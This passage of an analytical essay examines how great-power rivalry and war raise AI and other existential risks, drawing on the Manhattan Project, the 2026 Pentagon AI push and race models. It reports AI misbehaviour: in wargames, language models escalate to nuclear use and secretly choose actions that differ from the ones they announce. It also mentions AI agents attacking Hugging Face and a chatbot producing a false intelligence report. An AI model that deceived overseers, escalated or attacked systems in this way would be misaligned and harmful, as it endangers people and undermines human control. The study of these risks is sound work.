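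Hostility can change this result without changing how dangerous AI is. Suppose the state expected its rival to destroy it if it held back alone, making that outcome worth −20 instead of 0. It would then need to be at least 72% confident that the rival would also hold back before doing so itself. Few governments have that much confidence in an enemy, especially about work that is partly secret.

How much leaders value racing alone matters just as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the race as its supporters see it, with each state getting 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. When they first allow for the dangers, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Each state still does best by racing, whether the other races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). The situation becomes a trust dilemma only if leaders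 believe that even racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint.

Leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring dominance might also trust their own engineers to control it, or expect their rivals to give way instead of attacking. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think such leaders would be wrong, but these beliefs could still lead them to start a race.

They also show why a government that sees the danger might still go ahead. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as loss of control. It therefore accepts a 10% risk of human extinction. An agreement that convinced the United States that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%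 would reverse the decision, even if it trusted China no more than before on anything else.

A state's own choices also affect that 20%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a government that treats its rival's decision as fixed may help create the threat it fears. Even if a state is certain its rival will race, they are not sure it should race too, because extinction could be much worse than losing.

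## What wartime pressure has done to safety in practice

Few governments work out a break-even risk and then decide to run it. Safety tends to give way through smaller decisions about deadlines, secrecy and who may object. War, or the expectation of it, could weaken AI safety in at least six ways:

- The enemy's timetable sets the deadlines, so developers skip tests that would take longer.
- Secrecy hides a danger from people who could fix it, and sometimes from the people exposed to it.
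- The state can requisition companies, or dictate the terms on which it buys from them, so a developer may lose the power to refuse a use it thinks unsafe.
- Outside reviewers, such as independent evaluators, journalists and courts, lose access or defer to the military.
- Scientists on opposite sides stop talking, so neither can warn the other about a hazard.
- Armies give machines more authority, because a system that waits for human approval may be too slow.

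The best historical evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, where the scientists building the American atomic bomb had to consider whether their work might kill everyone on Earth. For AI, the best evidence so far is the 2026 war with Iran. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in that war than in any earlier one.

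### The Manhattan Project

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work out how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

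Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in person. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley group, checked Teller's assumptions and soon concluded that the reaction would die out, because the hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion produced it.

The physicists returned to the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before the first test in July 1945, but their fullest written analysis dates from August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses would exceed energy gains at any temperature. They added that more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

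#### Compton's limit

Accounts conflict on how much risk Compton would have accepted. In a 1956 memoir he recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

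That number is doubtful. The 1946 analysis compares rates of energy gain and loss, which gives a margin of safety but not a probability. Bethe later dismissed the figure and insisted that ignition had never been possible.

If Compton did set that limit, it was less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed that many people every five or six hours. An official who counted only people then alive, and thought the bomb would shorten the war by a day, could have justified a higher limit, though counting the loss of all future generations would justify a much lower one.

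In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence. This would be much harder than calculating whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as Hans Bethe did during the Second World War. Bethe could rely on well-tested physics, but nobody has a theory that reliably limits what an AI more capable than any yet built might do. Even calculations based on physics can be wrong if they leave something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

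During the Manhattan Project, physicists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This is some evidence that people can stop to check a risk in the middle of a war they fear losing. But it was an easy case, because the danger threatened the physicists themselves, a few people could study it without delaying anyone else, and they got the answer they hoped for. Everyone who studied it worked for the project, and nobody knows whether its leaders would have stopped if the calculation had left real doubt.

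German scientists faced the same question without contact with the Americans. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not give him a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be controlled.

#### Haste at Hanford

The Manhattan Project took less care over risks to other people. Its plant at Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The used reactor fuel contained a lot of radioactive iodine, which escaped into the air when workers dissolved the fuel to extract the plutonium. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for another 32 days would have eliminated about 94% of it.

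In 1945 Hanford's managers shortened the time that irradiated fuel was stored before processing so that Los Alamos could get plutonium for the bomb sooner. The plant released roughly half a million curies of radioactive iodine that year, compared with around 20 curies in the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. People living downwind drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass, and the government did not reveal the scale of the releases until 1986. A large study later found no clear link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, but nobody could have known that in 1945.

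#### What secrecy did

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he found them storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the army had not told them this could happen. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to help. He recalled telling the army that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved, and the army agreed to tell them.

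Secrecy can also alarm a rival. American physicists stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, a foreign government might draw the same conclusion.

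### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The United States adopted a wartime approach to AI about seven weeks before the war with Iran began. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda for what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

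The main memorandum launched seven leading projects. Their managers had to show progress every month and hold first demonstrations by July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Each military service, command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow quickly.

Hegseth openly accepted more risk in exchange for speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant technical AI alignment, or just agreement between different offices. Either way, he was telling commanders not to wait until everything was in order.

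The department kept its principles for responsible AI, which require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But the strategy called for giving AI tools to all three million of the department's military and civilian personnel. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million of them used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. It is hard to train that many people so quickly to check a chatbot's answers.

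### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

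On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. Contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department either.

Anthropic's reasons concerned privacy and AI safety. The Pentagon worried that a supplier able to build restrictions into a model could block lawful military work. The government dropped a claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the government could still point out that Anthropic trained the model and might change it through updates, and that Claude had refused some government requests, a problem Anthropic later fixed.

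Both sides have a point. A commander needs to know a tool will work, and in a democracy elected officials, not suppliers, normally decide which lawful weapons to use. But "lawful" is a weak limit on a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate, especially if the government interprets the law in secret. A lawful autonomous weapon can also be too unreliable to use.

The department did not act as if Claude were an urgent danger. Its commanders were at war and would not give up a tool they already relied on. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, US Central Command was using Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations in its campaign against Iran.

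The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under different laws. In August a federal judge in California rejected one as unlawful and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

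Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

Seventeen former national-security officials supported Anthropic in a court filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it blacklisted. This prediction about other companies may prove wrong. Anthropic itself kept both of its limits and lost its military work.

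### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The US military's main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). The military says that commanders still make every final decision, but Manson found that they are becoming less able to check the basis for those decisions.

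If an analyst needs ten minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets take about 170 hours of work and 5,000 take more than 800. To finish in one eight-hour shift, the military would need roughly 20 analysts for 1,000 targets and 100 for 5,000. If it had only 20 analysts for 5,000 targets, each target would get about two minutes.

Humans still cause some of the mistakes in a war that uses AI heavily. After American forces hit an Iranian elementary school during the campaign, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who built the target lists, though many people had suspected AI. Those people missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images, an error that Semafor's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military had also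 missed a note identifying the building as a school. It is unclear whether anyone did an optional check on the intelligence behind the target. Either better use of AI or a slower process might have saved the school.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest example of an AI error that could have led to a great-power confrontation also comes from this war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, draws on accounts from four people familiar with the episode, which took place that spring.

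*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command with intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East asked an AI chatbot about it. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

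The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary intelligence.

U.S. commanders prepared to intercept a Chinese ship. Military aircraft took off, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources described the intelligence report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

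#### What remains unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That difference may be small, because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with superficial changes, according to a former senior official quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was going.

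Accounts also differ on how the chatbot got the secret signals intelligence. Most suggest that the chatbot itself drew on government data, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it. TechRadar adds that nobody has said what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding team, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

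The most important unknown is why officials took a second look. If a rule required it, the system worked, though dangerously late, but if someone just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might not be caught. CNN's account relies entirely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to its questions.

It is also hard to say how close this came to war. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI, and without it leading to war. But China agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have been boarding a Chinese ship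 in the middle of a war, and China is now far stronger.

#### How rivalry came back as a risk of war

Officials who favour rapid adoption say the United States cannot fall behind in military AI because it may have to fight China one day. This rivalry helped give analysts access to chatbots before the military had a common way of checking the chatbots' output. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had also increased the pressure on analysts to report quickly. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

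So fear of China contributed to a careless use of AI, which nearly caused a confrontation with China. If Americans had boarded the ship, the crisis would probably have strengthened the case for adopting military AI even faster. This did not require superintelligence or an AI with goals of its own. The chatbot had no authority to order anything, and people made every decision after it answered.

Keeping a human in charge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research on "cognitive surrender", in which people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a source familiar with military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on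 friendly forces. One source said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but nobody has published a count.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armies may eventually ask AI for advice on whether to escalate a conflict, as well as for facts about cargo. Researchers have explored how it might respond by having language models play the leaders of imaginary states.

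The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 turns. Each model played three scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 runs. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

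More recently, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, and the actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

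At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Reached nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two, so 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions.

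GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a time limit would have thought it cautious, and might then have used it in a crisis with one.

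The models also never made a concession, though they had eight ways to do so, from a token gesture to complete surrender. When one side took nuclear action, the other reduced its level of violence only about a quarter of the time. This behaviour would be dangerous in an adviser, because most real crises end with somebody giving something up.

These games can't show how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. The models played characters, including a leader described as willing to take risks, and each game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. No real lives were at stake, and a model may behave differently when it has reason to think its answer matters. No people played the same games for comparison, and Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how humans reason. According to Payne's summary, an earlier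 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in 2024 did compare the two, and found that language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–Chinese crisis.

The games also leave out the people and institutions between an AI's advice and a missile launch. The ship incident suggests that they can fail but can also catch mistakes. A wrong answer that looks like a routine report seems a more immediate danger than a language model recommending a nuclear strike.

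### How war could slow AI or make it safer

War does not always speed up the development of a dangerous technology. In 1942 German officials concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept their programme small. The Soviet Union largely stopped its nuclear research after Germany invaded in 1941, and resumed it on a modest scale before the war ended. The United States, which was rich and out of reach of enemy bombers, was the only country to build an atomic bomb during the war.

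A government at war today would face a similar choice. It would probably put more money into advanced AI if it expected the technology to be decisive within months, but it might spend the money on missiles if it expected to wait five years. Heavy wartime borrowing would also tend to raise interest rates, which would hurt companies that borrow to build data centres.

War could also destroy the infrastructure AI depends on, for example if Taiwan lost its chip plants or if strikes like those on Gulf data centres happened on a larger scale. That might give safety researchers more time. But a government could reserve the remaining chips for military AI and automated research, as the United States stopped making civilian cars in 1942 to free its factories for weapons. There would then be less AI overall, but a larger share of it might be dangerous.

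#### Tighter security

War would give governments a strong reason to fix AI companies' poor security. A leading country that no longer feared theft could also be more patient.

The Manhattan Project shows the limits of secrecy. It had armed guards, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union important details of the bomb. The same kind of secrecy had kept workers at Oak Ridge from learning about a danger in their plant. Guarding an AI model's code and the computers that hold it should do less harm to safety than hiding test results or stopping researchers from discussing what went wrong.

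#### One authority over rival companies

A wartime government could also end the race between its own companies. It could make them share safety research, stop them from releasing models just to keep up with each other, and assign one team to a task that several now rush to finish. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams often reduces the danger.

The US government has shown it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 it imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was the first time a government had forced a company to withdraw a leading AI model, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later the government let a limited group of American partners use Mythos again. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to very few customers, after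 agreeing to let the government vet each one.

No company could have imposed such a pause on its competitors. But the government gave little explanation, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the pause. Giving one authority control over AI also makes safety depend on what that authority wants, and in March the same government had blacklisted Anthropic because the company insisted on limits of its own.

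It would also leave the foreign rival in place, and the authority might not slow down even if that rival dropped out. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the project had lost its original purpose. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and work continued at full speed.

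## Risk factors that raise several catastrophes at once

The haste and secrecy that weaken AI safety in wartime can also affect how governments handle pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a researcher who studied only one of these dangers would see only part of the harm a war could do. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls such shared causes existential risk factors. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *existential risk factor*, he defines a risk factor as anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and an existential security factor as anything that makes one less likely.

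Public-health researchers have long counted harm in a similar way. Doctors record deaths from lung cancer and heart disease separately, but researchers also estimate how many of those deaths would have been avoided if nobody smoked. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares great-power conflict to tobacco because it too could kill in several ways, including through nuclear winter and mass starvation, or through a failure to coordinate on advanced AI.

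### What is and isn't a risk factor

A direct risk could destroy humanity's prospects by itself, while a trigger sets off a disaster at a particular moment. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes a possible trigger. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time. If a war had followed, the lost plane would have been the trigger, but the crisis was the risk factor because it would have made many other accidents just as dangerous.

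A mere correlate of a danger rises and falls with it but doesn't cause it. Many Europeans bought iodine tablets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but banning the tablets would not have made nuclear war less likely. In an update to *The Precipice*, Ord makes a related distinction about climate change. Cutting emissions lowers the risk, while learning that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than people feared only shows that the risk was lower all along.

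The same event can play more than one of these roles. A large enough asteroid is a direct risk, and even a small one could be a trigger. In June 2002 one exploded over the Mediterranean with roughly the force of an early atomic bomb. An American general, Simon Worden, later warned that if it had exploded over India or Pakistan, which were then close to war, either country might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack. But asteroids are hardly a risk factor, because the chance of being hit by one does not make governments behave more dangerously.

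An engineered pandemic that killed nearly everyone would be a direct risk. Covid-19 was far less deadly, but it worsened relations between the United States and China and took up attention that governments needed for other problems, so it was probably a small risk factor. A pandemic could also be a trigger if a government mistook a natural outbreak for an attack.

Great-power war is mainly a risk factor. Humanity recovered from the Second World War, which killed about 66 million people, but a future war could be a direct risk if it escalated far enough. Expecting a war can also do harm even if none happens, because it leads governments to build weapons and withhold cooperation.

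### How war and rivalry raise other dangers

Clare argues that high international tension makes the world more dangerous even if no war breaks out. In Clare's account, tension was at its maximum in the Second World War and quite low after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from the Cold War.

#### New weapons

The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986. Military accidents and false alarms were common, and leaders were more likely to read them as hostile when relations were bad. Strong evidence therefore links rivalry to the danger of nuclear war. It is much less certain that a nuclear war would end civilisation for good. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next century.

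Actual fighting can also prompt new weapons programmes. Tse notes that India developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. The war only partly explains this, since China tested its own bomb in 1964.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly continued to develop biological weapons for decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax seldom spreads between people, but the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which spreads from person to person. Rivalry has therefore already led a great power to make dangerous pathogens and lose control of some of them. The rivalry did not make this inevitable, since President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, during the Cold War.

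A pathogen able to end civilisation is still hypothetical. Clare suggests that a state might release one by accident, after rivalry had led it to invest more in such weapons, or deliberately, in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. Biological weapons may become more tempting as they get cheaper, because they could deter an enemy for much less than nuclear weapons cost and are harder to monitor from abroad.

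#### Lost cooperation and weaker institutions

In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. That year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia's delegation reportedly held up efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. These cases show that hostility over one issue can stop work on an unrelated danger, though we can't tell from them how much the stalled talks would have achieved.

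Rivals can also cooperate when they see a clear benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviets donated much of the vaccine. A hot war would probably be worse for cooperation than a cold one, because fewer channels would survive it. If the United States and China went to war, for example, they might stop using their new channel for AI incidents when they most needed it.

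There is fairly good evidence, including the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, that rivalry makes governments hurry to adopt AI. The idea that this haste would lead people to lose control of a very powerful system is conjecture, because nobody has built one yet.

#### Lasting tyranny and harder recovery

Wars can change which values shape the world. Before the Second World War, fascists ruled several of the most powerful countries. After the war, democracy spread, and the victors built international institutions that promoted human rights. If an authoritarian state won the next great-power war, it might use digital surveillance to make its rule permanent.

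History supports the first part of this argument, that the winner of a major war can reshape the world. It gives much less support to the second, that a tyranny could then last indefinitely, because every past tyranny has eventually fallen or changed. AI could change that by doing the work of the soldiers and officials whose loyalty a dictator now needs. War can also end tyrannies, as it did in 1945, so its effect on the risk of tyranny depends partly on who wins.

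A large war could also leave survivors less able to cope with later catastrophes. After the Second World War, the United States spent about $150 billion in today's money rebuilding western Europe, and reconstruction worldwide cost trillions. Clare estimates that rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions, with fewer intact economies to pay for it. West Germany and Japan recovered within a generation, but they had American help. Clare guesses that humanity would eventually rebuild even after a collapse, though it might take a very long time, and a second disaster could strike in the meantime. No industrial civilisation has rebuilt without outside help, so this is conjecture too.

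### How much risk would disappear without great-power war

In the 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (80,000 Hours), Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the whole risk from asteroids.

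Much of this reduction probably has to come from safer AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human goals at about 10% over the century, which leaves roughly 6.7 points for everything else. If ruling out war did not make AI safer, it would have to remove a quarter of the other risk to produce the 1.7-point reduction. Anyone who thinks companies would race to build AI just as recklessly in a peaceful world should therefore expect peace to reduce the total risk by less.

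Clare asks the narrower question of how likely it is that a war will itself do lasting damage to humanity's future this century. He puts the probability between 0.05% and 2%. For the low figure, he starts with the 0.01% risk from nuclear weapons and attributes about half of it to major wars. He then assigns the same 0.005% to each of five routes to extinction, for a total of 0.025%: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented.

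Clare bases the high figure on a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which uses data on wars since 1816. In this model, any one war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, so fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high, partly because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, so he sets the upper limit at 1%. He then doubles both ends of the range to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently worsen the future.

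Clare also puts the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 at about 45%. If all the danger came from such wars, his range would mean that 0.1% to 4% of them end in existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks war would make people noticeably more likely to lose control of AI will find the low end hard to accept, because it includes only 0.005% for AI.

Ord's figure and Clare's range overlap, but they do not confirm each other. Ord includes the effects of fearing war and of failing to cooperate, which Clare leaves out. Both are informed guesses. Ord made his before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he writes in the update to his book that the chance of a nuclear war starting has since grown.

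### Advanced AI as a risk factor

Advanced AI could make pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war more likely even if it never escapes human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report based on workshops with more than 300 people, analyses these dangers with a formula from national-security planning:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might do harm and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI can raise all three at once. In an attack on a power grid, for example, AI might help a less skilled group write the malicious code, the grid might depend on AI software that its operators don't fully understand, and the failure might spread before anyone could respond. The formula multiplies the three parts, so if AI raised each by half, the risk would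 be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as high. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally because the parts affect one another. Attackers, for instance, change their methods when defences improve.

The report also draws on two theories of accidents. Normal accident theory holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts are so closely linked that failures spread faster than operators can understand them. The other theory is based on organisations that run dangerous systems safely, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations test constantly, learn from small mistakes and let the people closest to a problem stop work. Such habits are security factors, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks they are hard to maintain amid rapid innovation and competition. Rivalry can therefore make AI more dangerous. AI can in turn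 increase the danger from that rivalry, as it did when a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

Whether AI is mainly a risk factor or also a direct risk depends on what kind of technology it turns out to be. The report contrasts a "normal technology" view, in which people remain the source of the threat and AI makes them more capable, with an "autonomous power" view, in which AI systems could become a threat themselves. Two months after the report came out in May 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes the "autonomous power" view harder to dismiss, though it did not show that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

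AI can also be a security factor, for example by helping defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life, and that a country good at withstanding them could overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first. If governments believed this, they would have a self-interested reason to invest in resilience and less reason to rush AI development.

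### Why disasters cluster

A shared risk factor makes catastrophes more likely to happen together. Suppose two catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic and a serious loss of control of AI, each have a 2% chance of happening in a peaceful century and a 10% chance in one with a great-power war. The chance of such a war is 20%. Suppose also that neither catastrophe causes the other. The overall chance of each is then

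0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 3.6% of 3.6%, or about 0.13%. But the true figure is

0.8 × (2% × 2%) + 0.2 × (10% × 10%) = 0.23%

They therefore happen together about 1.8 times as often as they would if they were independent.

| | Century without war | Century with war | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catastrophe | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Both | 0.04% | 1% | 0.23% |
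| At least one | 4.0% | 19% | 7.0% |

In this example, war does most of its harm by making each catastrophe more likely on its own. Ruling out war would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe from 7.0% to 4.0%, a reduction of about 43%. The chance of both is small whether or not war is ruled out. Ord makes a similar point about "double catastrophes". Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only once in 10,000 times, so the combination can be a large part of the total risk only if the events are strongly connected.

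Disasters that people could survive one at a time can be harder to survive when they happen together. A country hit by a pandemic can usually get medicine and food from abroad, but not if its suppliers are at war or also in crisis. A government that planned for each disaster separately might have counted on the same hospitals, troops and foreign help in every plan.

### Whether anything bad counts as a risk factor

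Ord's definition is very broad. Poor education, corruption and slow economic growth could all make humanity slightly worse at avoiding catastrophe, so almost anyone who works on a social problem could claim to be reducing existential risk. Ord calls the idea a "dangerous observation" because he worries that people will use it to justify general good works that already have plenty of support, and neglect specific dangers that few people are working on.

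Ord estimates the size of each factor by asking how much total risk would disappear without it. He guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, less than great-power war does. The estimate depends heavily on which dangers a factor affects. Using the figures in *The Precipice*, raising the 10% risk from AI by a tenth would add 1 percentage point, while doubling the 0.1% risk from nuclear war would add 0.1 points.

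A large risk factor may still be a poor target for someone who wants to reduce risk. Clare thinks that lowering the chance of great-power conflict by a given proportion is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a specific danger such as a biological catastrophe. Even if reducing conflict also reduced five such dangers, the same effort might do twice as much good spent directly on one of them. He calls this a very rough calculation.

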